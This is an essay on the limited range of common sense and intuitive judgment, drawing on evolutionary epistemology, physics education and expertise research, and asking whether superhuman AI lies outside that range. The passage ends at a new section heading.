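# The domain of validity of intuitive judgment, and whether superhuman AI lies outside it

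## What does it mean to say that common sense has a limited range?

Many scientists and philosophers hold that common sense has a limited range, meaning that it is reliable about the kinds of things humans evolved among and deal with every day, but unreliable about things that are very fast, small, old or large. People are good at judging whether a thrown ball will reach them, for instance, but bad at judging what happens near the speed of light. This view has recently become useful for assessing claims about machines far smarter than any human. Such claims often sound absurd, but if these machines lie outside the range of common sense, that may be only weak evidence against them.

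*When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) tested something close to the first half of this contrast. Six people with at least eleven years' experience of ball sports stood in a gymnasium, 20 metres from a machine that shot tennis balls towards them, some short and some over their heads. They had to catch as many as they could and call "no" the moment they realised a ball was out of reach. They caught about half and called "no" on about 40%, on average 1.4 seconds after launch, while the ball was still in the air. Nobody called "no" and then made the catch, and they missed a ball without calling "no" on only 5.4% of trials. The lack of mistaken "no" calls somewhat overstates their accuracy, since a person who has just given up on a ball has little reason to keep running after it. *Can I catch this ball and do I know if I can?* (Damle, Bootsma and Zaal, 2024) reported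 a more modest result. Fifteen young adults slid a paddle across a screen to meet virtual balls, some of which arrived in 0.6 seconds, and judged their own reach correctly on over 75% of trials. In both experiments, people had to judge whether they could get to the ball, which is arguably harder than judging whether it will come to them where they stand.

Everyday intuitions about time and speed fail near the speed of light. In Einstein's theory of relativity, light has the same speed for every observer, and the time between two events depends on how the observer moves. In *Students' difficulties in understanding the basic principles of relativity after standard instruction*, Gousopoulos, Kapotis and Kalkanis (2023) questioned 45 undergraduates in Athens, none of them majoring in physics, after a course of thirteen 45-minute lessons. After the course, 77.7% still held that time is absolute.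 Two thirds correctly stated that the speed of light never varies, but then added speeds in the everyday way when a problem required combining them. Everyday addition works for a ball thrown from a train. But if a ship travels at 60% of the speed of light and fires a probe forward at 60% of the speed of light relative to itself, adding the speeds gives 120%. Einstein's formula divides that sum by 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 and gives 88%.

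A single class of 45 is weak evidence, but *Teaching and learning special relativity theory in secondary and lower undergraduate education* (Alstein, Krijtenburg-Lewerissa and van Joolingen, 2021) reviewed 40 articles and found that students struggle with special relativity at every level of education. *Student understanding of time in special relativity* (Scherr) reports that many students end up believing that simultaneity is relative while still believing that it is absolute, and sense no conflict between the two.

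### The terms

An intuitive judgment is a verdict that something seems right or wrong, reached without conscious reasoning, like the fielder's "no". A comment beneath *Your Intuitions Are Not Magic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes intuition as a sense of the similarities between a new problem and problems one has worked on before. If that is roughly right, it explains why intuitive judgments are so useful, and why they might fail on problems unlike any that came before.

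Common sense is the set of intuitive judgments that nearly everyone shares about ordinary things, people and events. The philosopher Joanna Lawson defines it similarly in *Common Sense in Metaphysics*, as how the world appears to people in ordinary experience. She holds that common sense is stable from one person to the next, whereas "mere intuition" varies. A philosopher's hunch is therefore not common sense just because the philosopher finds it obvious, and Lawson would use cognitive science to check whether it qualifies.

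Researchers can measure how widely common sense is shared. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes a method in which Whiting and Watts asked people, for each claim in a long list, whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most people would. A claim is common sense to the degree that people agree on it and know that they agree. With 2,046 raters and 4,407 claims, plainly worded, factual claims about everyday physical reality fit this definition best, according to the abstract reproduced in National Affairs' *Who Knows*. Beyond such claims, the range of shared beliefs shrinks quickly. The University of Pennsylvania's *Commonsensicality* reports that when the researchers looked for groups of people who held the same set of beliefs, they found mostly groups with few people or few beliefs. All but ten of the participants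 came from the United States, so the results describe agreement almost entirely among Americans. A verdict that some claim about AI is absurd may well be an intuitive judgment without being common sense, because there may be no shared judgments on the subject.

Calibration is the fit between how sure someone is and how often they are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of a hundred events given a 70% chance each, about seventy happen. The word also covers the feedback process that produces this fit. Experiments on catching and hitting show how specific that process can be. People are poor at judging acceleration by eye, yet they intercept falling balls with ease. Brenner, Abalo Rodriguez and colleagues (2016), in *How Can People Be so Good at Intercepting Accelerating Objects*, asked people to tap on targets that sped up or slowed down. Neither telling them beforehand how the next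 target would slow down nor letting them watch several targets first reduced their errors. The errors shrank quickly once people tapped targets with the same deceleration several times in a row, presumably because they were correcting for their last miss.

A domain of validity is the range of conditions within which a method, a theory or a kind of judgment gives answers accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for balls and trains, but not for the probe in the example above. (Relativity covers balls and trains as well, but 73.3% of the Athens students thought it applied only at enormous speeds or masses, mistakenly giving it the kind of limit that belongs to Newton's mechanics.) The domain also depends on the purpose. In *The Topic(s) of the Upcoming Book*, the physicist Matt Strassler (2023) asked his readers when common sense is a help and when it is a hindrance.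 He then told one of them that clouds are not white but only look white to the human eye, and that nothing in the physical world corresponds to "white". The ordinary judgment is good enough for a painter but fails for a physicist who wants to describe the light. The cloud's size, speed and age are the same in both cases, so size and speed alone cannot determine where common sense fails.

### Three claims that people run together

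Writers on the topic move freely between three different claims: that intuition is sometimes wrong, that it is wrong in a predictable set of cases, and that a given subject belongs to that set. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the next.

Hardly anyone disputes that intuition is sometimes wrong. It can be wrong even about familiar things. *History of Scientists?* (2010), a paper on early experiments with moving bodies, recounts the psychologist Michael McCloskey's finding that most students expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down. In fact it keeps the runner's forward speed and lands further on. A dropped ball is slow and middle-sized, and many of the people who get the question wrong could presumably catch it. Such errors may justify trusting intuition somewhat less in general, but they give no reason to trust it less about galaxies or computers than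 about balls.

To claim that intuition fails in a predictable region, we need a way to identify that region in advance. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offered one when the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him on the podcast *Mindscape*. He said that common sense comes from experience of "relatively low energy, middle-sized slow-moving stuff on earth", and that neither evolution nor upbringing nor social pressure gives us any particular reason to expect sound judgments at very different scales. *The Epistemology of Contemporary Physics* (2024) states more bluntly that people form their intuition through large-scale everyday experience, and so cannot make reliable intuitive judgments about the quantum or the cosmological world.

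Two kinds of opponent reject the view that common sense has a limited range. Emanuel Derman, in *What Humans Can Do*, replies to a similar remark by Richard Dawkins. He points out that physicists learn everything they know about electrons from instruments with human-scale pointers, yet acquire an excellent intuition for electrons. If he is right, common sense has a limited range in beginners, but training can extend it. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that intuitions are generally unreliable, since they vary across cultures and shift with the wording of a question. This gives the limited-range view little support, because that view requires intuition to be more reliable in some areas than in others. His colleague Nevin Climenhaga, in *When Are Intuitions a Good Guide to Reality?*, answers that there are legitimate ways to sort the reliable intuitions from the rest.

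The final claim, that a given subject lies where common sense is unreliable, needs separate evidence for each subject. Schwitzgebel makes this claim about AI. He told Carroll that people have had no experience with sophisticated AI systems, so nobody should expect their intuitions about these systems to be well tuned. But he was talking about whether the systems are conscious. It does not follow that people have equally poor intuitions about what the systems will do, or about what companies and governments will do with them. Someone could agree that common sense fails for quantum physics and still hold that an AI system is a fairly ordinary object, a computer in a warehouse that someone owns and pays to power.

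### The argument about superhuman AI

Put together, the claims yield a short argument, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intuition is trustworthy only where evolution or experience calibrated it.
2. Minds far smarter than humans lie outside that region.
3. So the feeling that a claim about such minds is absurd is weak evidence against the claim.

The word "only" is the part of premise 1 that most needs support. The fielders and the students of relativity show that intuition can be good when it has been calibrated and bad when it has not, but they do not rule out good intuition without calibration. To test the premise, we have to ask whether evolution fitted the human mind only to middle-sized things, the part of the world that the philosopher Gerhard Vollmer called the mesocosm, and when experience makes intuition reliable.

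Premise 2 concerns superhuman AI, which in the narrow sense means AI that outperforms the best humans in one field, as chess programs have done for decades. A more ambitious example is the "Superhuman AI Researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point where a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all its human ones than employ the world's best human team without AI, and forecasts it for 2027. In the general sense, superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly all fields, usually called superintelligence. The premise is much more plausible for superintelligence than for a chess program, since anyone who has played a few games against a chess program has a well-calibrated expectation of the next result.

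As of December 2026, AI is superhuman in some fields and fails at easy tasks in others. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Already in March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer some 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Yet AI still makes mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions, most of them very simple. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when they were given four tries at each question in a set of four closely related ones, they got every answer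 right only 85.8% of the time.

That last test bears on premise 2. Kelly and colleagues included a question only if at least one leading model had failed it and the failure looked "logically absurd" beside the model's other abilities. One question requires counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. People expect a mind that can do advanced mathematics to be able to count mugs, as any human mathematician can, but that expectation is sometimes wrong about AI. Because the testers selected for such failures, the result doesn't show how common they are. (The questions weren't trivial for people, since a single person answering the original version of each was right 90.8% of the time.) But the result does suggest that common sense about which abilities go together is already a poor guide to existing AI, which is well short of superintelligence.

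A general impression that AI is strange does not establish premise 2. Physicists can calculate where an approximation breaks down, and it matters whether there is a comparable way to tell where intuitions about AI fail. It also matters whether the usual claims about superhuman AI depend on its unfamiliar aspects or on familiar things such as money, rivalry and human error. Even if most people's intuitions about the unfamiliar aspects fail, AI researchers might have better ones, or the gradual release of stronger systems might keep everyone's intuitions up to date.

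"Weak evidence" has a fairly exact meaning in the conclusion. A feeling of absurdity is evidence against a claim to the extent that false claims provoke it more often than true ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of false claims and 5% of true ones sound absurd on some everyday subject. Someone who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, then finds it absurd, should lower that to 5%. Now suppose that on a remote subject, where many claims sound absurd whether or not they are true, the figures are 60% and 50%. The same person should then lower the chance only to about 45%. The feeling is still a reason to doubt the claim, but any decent argument could outweigh it. This leaves open how far the feeling justifies a Moorean shift, in which one rejects an argument's premise because its conclusion is even harder to believe.

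Very different predictions can seem absurd. Often the prediction is catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that if AI comes to improve itself as soon as current trends suggest, everyone will likely die, and many readers will dismiss that on its face. Utopia, such as an end to disease and poverty within a generation, sounds just as far-fetched. But the idea that little will change can also seem absurd, particularly to people who have watched an agent do a week of their own work overnight. Sceptics about the pace of progress need not believe that little will change. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls present systems impressive but argues that on real work inside OpenAI and Google they fall far short of the best-known forecasts. If step 3 holds, it weakens the feeling of absurdity as an objection to all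 of these predictions, but it doesn't support any of them, since a claim does not become likely because the case against it was poor. Whether someone who accepts the argument should be alarmed, reassured or undecided depends on other evidence.

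## Did evolution fit the human mind only to middle-sized things?

The view that evolution set the range of common sense grew out of a biologist's reading of Immanuel Kant. In the eighteenth century, Kant held that the mind brings to experience the notions that things are in space, happen in time and have causes. People cannot learn these notions from experience, because without them there would be no experience to learn from. He argued that the notions fit the world as it appears to us because the mind helps to shape that world, and that they fit only that world.

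In 1941 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued instead that the structures people use to organise their experience are evolved adaptations, according to the University of Basel's *Dimensions of Reality*. Each person has these structures before any experience of their own, but the species acquired them through the experience of countless ancestors. Wuketits (1986), in *Evolution as a Cognition Process*, gives the example of a leopard, which perceives antelopes realistically because its genes carry the results of many earlier leopards' hunts. Lorenz regarded even the laws of pure reason as working hypotheses that had survived millions of years of testing. But a hypothesis that has passed every test under one set of conditions may still fail under another.

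The American psychologist Donald Campbell named this field evolutionary epistemology (epistemology is the study of knowledge). He also argued that learning, thought and science work by trial and selection, much as the evolution of species does. The view that common sense has a limited range concerns only how minds evolved, so it doesn't depend on this further claim. Vollmer, in *Mesocosm and Objective Knowledge* (1984), credits Lorenz and Campbell, among others, with outlining the field and Karl Popper with adopting it. Vollmer developed it in a 1975 book.

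Vollmer, as quoted by Wuketits, defined the mesocosm as "that section of the real world we cope with in perceiving and acting". Welsch (2012), in *Man and World Seen in the Light of Evolution*, describes it as covering near and middle distances, sizes and weights roughly like those of the human body, and low to medium speeds. The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized the same idea as "Middle World". In a conversation with David Attenborough that Derman quotes, Dawkins said that humans evolved to understand medium-scale things that move at a medium pace, and so cannot cope with quantum physics or relativity.

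### How selection could produce a limited range

The argument that evolution fitted the mind to the mesocosm starts from the fact that accurate judgment often helps an animal survive. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson remarked that a monkey that could not realistically perceive the branch it jumped for soon died, and so did not become one of our ancestors. Wuketits reproduces a list, after Vollmer, of ways in which the eye fits its surroundings. For instance, the retina responds to the wavelengths that the sun emits most strongly, which the atmosphere also lets through.

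But brainpower uses a lot of resources. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *Biology & Philosophy*) reports an argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker that if our ancestors could spread their genes without understanding the universe at large, it would have been wasteful for natural selection to give them brains that could. Human vision is similarly limited to what is useful. A single receptor in the retina can respond to one photon, the smallest possible amount of light, but people see light only when several neighbouring receptors fire at once. Receptors sometimes misfire, so a lone signal is not reliable evidence of light.

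Finally, selection cannot correct an error that never harms anyone. The theory of relativity applies to a hunter running at 10 metres per second, but if she ran without a break for 70 years, she would age only about a millionth of a second less than the people who stayed at home. That difference would not affect her ability to find food, so selection had no way to favour hunters with a feeling for relativity. Wuketits concludes that innate mechanisms stop working reliably outside the area in which they evolved. For walking, even the moon is outside that area. Welsch recalls that the first astronauts there jumped when they tried to take a step, because human muscles and habits of movement suit the earth's gravity.

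This last part of the argument doesn't fully support Wuketits's conclusion. Without feedback we have no particular reason to expect good judgment, but whether the judgment is actually bad depends on how much the unfamiliar region resembles the familiar one. Counting works as well for galaxies as for everyday objects. Newton explained how planets stay in orbit by asking his readers to imagine a cannon firing horizontally from a high mountain. The faster the ball, the further it travels before it lands, until at some speed it falls all the way round the earth. With a little guidance, an everyday intuition about thrown objects gives the right answer about the solar system. The argument from evolution therefore doesn't establish that intuition is trustworthy only where evolution or experience calibrated it. It supports the weaker claim that evolution gives us no assurance that intuition is right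 outside that range.

### Does selection favour truth at all?

Some critics doubt that evolution gives us reason to trust our judgment even about middle-sized things. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that anyone who believes in unguided evolution has no reason to trust their own brain. He reasons that beliefs affect survival only through behaviour, and a false belief may lead to the same behaviour as a true one. Belief in unguided evolution is also a product of the brain, so he considers it self-defeating.

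False beliefs that work are easy to find. Wilkins (2011), in *Evolution and truth*, mentions Amazonian tribes who use poisons from frogs. The poison works whether or not a tribe's explanation of it, which may involve magic, is true. He also points out that a jumpy animal may do better than an accurate one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal uses 1 unit of energy when it runs from a noise and loses the equivalent of 1,000 when it ignores a leopard. It should then run whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1 in 1,000, even though nearly all of its alarms at that level will be false. Wilkins thinks people make similar mistakes about ordinary dangers, such as fearing home invaders far more than family members, though a family member is more likely to attack them.

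Hoffman's *Interface theory of perception* extends the doubt to perception itself. It compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but look nothing like the circuits they control. Hoffman tested the idea by having different ways of perceiving compete in evolutionary games, mathematical contests in which strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves. Strategies tuned to the true structure of the world routinely lost to strategies tuned to payoffs.

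An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that ponds contain a mineral at levels from 1 to 10, and that an animal needs a moderate amount, so that drinking earns it 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 9, 7, 5, 3 or 1 points as the level rises. The animal has only two sensations, blue and grey. If it sees levels 1 to 5 as blue and 6 to 10 as grey, its sensations follow the true order of the levels, but they don't help it choose a pond, because blue and grey ponds both give it 5 points on average. If it sees levels 4 to 7 as blue and the rest as grey, it can't tell very low levels from very high ones, but blue ponds give it 8 points on average and grey ones only 3.

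Critics of the theory reply that such results depend on the choice of payoffs. If more of the mineral were always better, the animal that sorted ponds into low and high would also be the one that chose well. Critics have also modelled payoffs that vary with the animal's surroundings, which they consider more realistic, and found that knowing the objective structure of the world was valuable. According to the University of Basel's *Surviving in an Ambiguous World*, an animal also gains more from telling similar things apart when it has more ways of responding. If our animal also bathes in the ponds, and high levels of the mineral burn its skin, it needs to tell high levels from low ones. Humans do a huge number of different things with the same objects, so they presumably benefit more from seeing them accurately than most animals do.

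Welsch also argues from other species. Bees fly around trees rather than through them, so they apparently treat solid bodies as solid, as mammals do. Hoffman could answer that many species share the same useful fiction, but it would then be hard to explain why that fiction is so useful to animals with such different bodies and needs, unless something in the world corresponds to it. Piccari (2025), in *Perception, Representation, and Epistemic Reference*, takes an intermediate position, that perception gives indirect knowledge of what exists without corresponding to it.

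Boudry and Vlerick, in earlier work, and the philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins answer the more general doubt by arguing that human survival depended on understanding the natural world, so we should expect human brains to find it intelligible. Large brains have disadvantages that would have kept them from evolving if they had not made the world easier to understand. This seems a good answer to Plantinga for matters where our ancestors' lives depended on being right, but it gives no support for matters where nothing depended on it, which leaves us with roughly the limited range that Vollmer described.

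The dispute with Hoffman matters less than it might seem for most uses of common sense, because judgments only have to be accurate enough for their purpose. A fielder can judge whether a ball is within reach even if the real ball is nothing like what he sees. It matters more whose purposes evolution served. Wilkins repeats the philosopher David Hull's joke that evolution is like a military academy whose officers are well suited to winning past wars. Intuition may therefore mislead us even about middle-sized things if we now want something from it that our ancestors did not.

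### Circularity and hindsight

Using biology to judge the minds that produced biology may seem circular. If human judgment is unreliable outside the mesocosm, the theory of evolution should be among the first theories to doubt, since it deals with hundreds of millions of years. Vollmer devoted a paper to this objection, *On Supposed Circularities in an Empirically Oriented Epistemology*.

The theory of evolution rests on fossils, breeding experiments and genetic sequences, which people can examine at a human scale and argue about with others. They don't have to rely on intuitions about long periods of time. Evolutionary epistemologists also don't try to prove from nothing that human faculties are reliable, which would be circular. Wuketits describes them as hypothetical realists, who treat even the existence of the world as a conjecture, though a very good one. They can still check whether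 the scientific account of the human mind is consistent with humans having done the science. The check would have failed if biologists had found that people cannot reliably read a dial or compare two bones, because that finding would have undermined the evidence for biology itself.

People also don't have to accept what their faculties first tell them. Welsch describes an illusion that Aristotle knew. If you cross your index and middle fingers and put a small object between them, you feel two objects. Looking at your hand corrects the belief, and Welsch says that people who practise and understand why the illusion occurs can gradually lose the feeling too. Scientists make such corrections more systematically. Wilkins attributes the success of science to specialisation, published records and institutions whose members have reason to challenge each other's claims.

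A more serious problem is that evolutionary epistemologists drew the boundary of the mesocosm with hindsight. By 1941, physicists had known for decades that relativity and quantum mechanics clash with common sense. Lorenz and Vollmer explained these failures after the fact. If we take Vollmer's definition literally, the mesocosm is the part of the world that we cope with, so it is trivial that we cope with it, and anyone can place a new failure outside the boundary.

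To avoid this, we have to set the bounds by what our ancestors dealt with, whether or not people judge it well. Welsch's distances, weights and speeds come close to that. The thesis then has some clear exceptions. Most students misjudge McCloskey's dropped ball, which is well within the bounds, while an everyday intuition succeeds far outside them in the case of Newton's cannonball. The bounds probably also need to include complexity. Winds and clouds are familiar, but Boudry and colleagues note that no scientist could model the climate with an unaided brain.

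The thesis is more plausible as a claim that untrained people tend to misjudge a subject more often the further it lies from anything our ancestors dealt with. Researchers could test this by asking people equally difficult questions about familiar and unfamiliar scales and counting the errors, although equal difficulty would be hard to define. Until they do, we can use evolution to explain why intuition fails on some remote subject better than we can use it to predict where the failures begin.

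### Are some subjects closed to human minds?

Some philosophers are much more pessimistic and conclude that human knowledge, not just intuition, has a limited range. Critics call them the "new mysterians". According to Boudry and colleagues, the linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism of biology that humans have cognitive limits. In his view, dogs will never understand prime numbers, and human science depends on a "science forming faculty" that must have limits of its own. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that the structure of any finite mind restricts which thoughts it can have. His argument doesn't depend on evolution, so it would apply to a superintelligence too.

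Colin McGinn, who coined the term "cognitive closure", has developed the position in most detail. He thinks that humans understand things by dividing them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. This works for most of nature, but in his view conscious experience is not made up of the brain's parts combined by such laws, so humans will never understand how the brain produces it. *"The End of Science"* (Riegler, 1998) quotes McGinn's comparison of humans trying to explain consciousness with slugs trying to do Freudian psychoanalysis.

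Boudry and colleagues reply that the mysterians conflate several limits. The most important distinction is between representational access, the ability to form an accurate theory of something, and imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of what the theory says. They illustrate it with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. To turn a square into a cube, we copy the square and join each corner to its copy. That doubles the corners from 4 to 8 and gives two sets of 4 edges plus 4 joining edges, or 12 in all. Doing the same to a cube gives a tesseract, with 16 corners and 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Anybody can check this arithmetic, but most people who do still have no idea what a tesseract would look like. Physicists also have an accurate theory of curved spacetime, which GPS receivers rely on, but they cannot picture the curvature as they picture an apple falling from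 a tree.

According to Boudry and colleagues, McGinn moves from one kind of limit to the other. He claims that humans cannot reach the correct theory of mind and brain, but much of his evidence is that people feel intensely confused when they think about the problem. Quantum mechanics is as bewildering as any subject, yet its predictions are extremely accurate. If McGinn says that humans are closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with having an excellent theory, and his thesis is much less interesting than it sounded. If he says that they are not, then bewilderment is very weak evidence of closure.

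They also distinguish between bare and scaffolded brains. A bare brain works alone, while a scaffolded one has the help of writing, mathematics, instruments and other people. Humans cannot see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, but they have built detectors that turn both into something they can see or hear. Collaboration also extends human abilities. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was found, but the physicists involved understand it collectively. Since people can combine these aids and keep inventing new ones, we can infer little about what humanity can find out from the limits of what one person can work out alone.

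Boudry and colleagues also ask what it would be like to reach a limit. The mysterians seem to imagine a wall that stops all progress at a definite point. Boudry and colleagues think a swamp is more likely, where each step takes more effort than the last but the next step never becomes impossible. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who observed that every advance in science makes the next one harder and calls for a further division of labour.

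Their best illustration is a thought experiment. Alien anthropologists visit the earth about 40,000 years ago and write a report on its human inhabitants. They note that humans evolved among medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and that none has ever travelled close to the speed of light or been near a very massive object. The aliens infer that humans have no innate capacity to understand curved spacetime or quantum wave functions, and predict that they will never understand either as long as their biology stays the same. Human biology has changed little since then, but humans now have good theories of both.

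The aliens correctly reported that evolution had given humans no feeling for curved spacetime, but they wrongly predicted that humans could therefore never find out about it. Anyone who says today that a subject is beyond human understanding merely because we did not evolve to deal with it makes the same inference.

Boudry and colleagues are less convincing about the burden of proof. They ask the mysterians to show that no combination of aids, including ones that nobody has yet invented, will bring us any closer to solving a supposed mystery. Hardly anyone could show that, even about a problem that humans really could never solve. Their historical evidence is also selective, perhaps unavoidably, since we can list solved problems but not the ones that nobody has been able to formulate. Still, they claim only that it is premature to announce permanent limits, not that they have ruled them out.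 They add that McGinn would need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that humans can never explain it.

A limit that only slows us down can still be a serious obstacle. It took humans nearly all of those 40,000 years to arrive at modern physics, and someone who has to decide this year gains little from a theory that is only possible in principle. Riegler suggests that we could also get around human limits by letting computers do the reasoning. He cites the computer proof of the four-colour conjecture in the 1970s, which took hundreds of hours of calculation. This might produce knowledge that no human grasps intuitively, much as physicists can use a theory of curved spacetime without picturing it.

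### How physicists acquire intuition

Even imaginative understanding improves with practice. Boudry and colleagues quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observes that the motion of the earth, deadly microbes and the emptiness of solid matter once offended common sense as much as anything in quantum mechanics does now. People eventually got used to these ideas. (Getting used to an idea is not quite the same as understanding it, of course. Many people accept that a table is mostly empty space without having any feeling for why a cup doesn't fall through it.)

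Quantum mechanics is a hard test because it has so little in common with everyday experience. Suppose that a photon can reach a detector by two routes, and that it arrives 25% of the time when only one of them is open, whichever one that is. With both open, it can arrive anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, whereas common sense suggests 50%. This is because each route has an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex, and we have to add the amplitudes before squaring the size of the total. If both amplitudes are 0.5, the total is 1 and the photon always arrives. If one is 0.5 and the other is −0.5, the total is 0 and the photon never arrives.

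Physicists make sense of such results partly through analogies. Ripples on a pond can cancel where the crest of one meets the trough of another, and someone who has seen this may find the missing photon a little less strange. Boudry and colleagues say that even Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, is best approached as a property of waves in general. A very short sound, for instance, has no definite pitch. Analogies can also build on one another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which people had learned to understand through Newton's cannonball. Physicists later abandoned Rutherford's picture, but students still use it on the way to a better one.

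With enough practice, physicists no longer need to calculate everything. According to Boudry and colleagues, one of whom is a physicist, beginners have to trust the mathematics and work through even trivial results. Experts can often tell that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why, and a quick estimate often tells them roughly what answer to expect. They rely on this ability in research, where few problems have the exact solutions found in textbooks. But even experts can never do without the mathematics, and many may never have a complete intuitive understanding of quantum phenomena.

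Derman, a physicist by training, is more confident. He suggests that evolution determined what we react to rather than what we can understand. In his view, physicists understand electrons better than anyone understands anything else, and he cites lasers, PET scanners and carbon dating as results of that understanding. These inventions are excellent evidence of representational access but weaker evidence of intuition, because people who calculated everything and had no feeling for electrons might have built the same machines. The experts' ability to spot a wrong answer is better evidence of intuition, though it comes from physicists' descriptions of themselves and their students rather than from a measured success rate.

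Derman is right that training can extend intuition far beyond the mesocosm, but physicists developed quantum mechanics before they had good intuitions about electrons. The theory made accurate predictions, and later generations acquired their intuitions by working with it and checking their guesses against calculations and experiments. That kind of training requires a reliable source of correct answers.

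The mesocosm limits unaided intuition rather than knowledge. Curved spacetime seemed absurd to many people and turned out to be real, so the feeling of absurdity was a poor reason to reject it. But physicists accepted it because the theory made predictions that observers could check, not because common sense is unreliable about such things. On a remote subject where nobody has such a theory, we can't simply replace intuition with something better, so it matters how much experience has improved our intuitions.

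## When does experience make intuition reliable, and when does it not?

Experience gave physicists a feeling for electrons, but plenty of people work in a field for decades without judging it any better than a beginner does. Psychologists used to disagree about which outcome was typical. Gary Klein studied experts with impressive intuitions, such as the commanders of firefighting crews, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuitions went wrong. They spent several years comparing their views and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they proposed two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain cues with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

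Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Klein found that commanders under time pressure usually thought of only one course of action, rather than comparing two as he had expected. They imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they foresaw no problem. Their first idea was usually good because they had seen, heard about and imagined so many fires. Chess masters find good moves in much the same way, and by one estimate they can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

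Experts can recognize a situation correctly even when they can't explain how. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them in detail about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers built a training course on them. The nurses had therefore been responding to real signs of infection, which other people could learn to recognize.

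Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history depends on too many accidents. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

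This conclusion goes a little beyond Tetlock's evidence. A forecaster who waits ten years to find out whether she was right gets very little feedback, so she might fail even if there were regularities to learn. Regularities can also be too weak for anybody to learn from experience. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between experts' judgments and mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 and the experts in 8, with no difference in the rest. Kahneman and Klein explain that a rule can use weak cues that people miss and, unlike a person, weighs them the same way every time.

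The two conditions apply to tasks rather than to people. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. We therefore can't infer much about an expert's intuitions on one task from her record on another, even in the same profession.

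Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions. This consensus gives considerable support to the premise that intuition is trustworthy only where evolution or experience calibrated it. Kahneman and Klein write that without a chance to learn, an intuition can be valid only by luck. But they also accept that people without specific experience fall back on heuristics, simple mental shortcuts that are often useful and sometimes badly wrong. An uncalibrated intuition therefore deserves less trust than a calibrated one, but it may still deserve some.

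### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can be quick, plentiful and misleading. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid before any clear symptoms appeared. He diagnosed patients by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. This gave them typhoid, so his diagnoses always proved correct.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where someone learns with the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. Outcomes in a kind environment can still be hard to predict. Good poker players lose many hands, but the odds they learned from last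 year's hands still hold this year.

Their main example is a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants. If she hires only people who score above 10, she never finds out how the others would have done, so she can't tell whether the test works. If she also gives the people she hires excellent mentors, they will do well partly for that reason, and the test will look better than it is. Hiring more people in the same way wouldn't correct either mistake, because every new case would leave out the same information, yet after twenty years she might well be very confident in the test.

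Hogarth and colleagues also count an environment as wicked when people have to make predictions beyond the range of what they have observed. This describes the limits of intuition better than size or speed alone. Intuition's reliability depends on whether the cases someone is judging resemble the cases they learned from, and these can differ even when everything involved is middle-sized. Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of dams, which stop small floods and so lead people to build on the flood plain. When a large flood comes, it does so much harm that the average yearly damage goes up. The residents' experience of floods was accurate, but it included only small ones, and they treated those as an upper limit.

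Researchers can sometimes make a wicked environment kinder. When Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the outcomes of a chance process one after another, instead of describing the process in words, they gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, find the same pattern across the field. People make smaller errors when they can practise with concrete feedback than when researchers describe a situation to them once. But making an environment kinder, like training physicists, works only where somebody already has a good theory of the process.

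### Growth that multiplies

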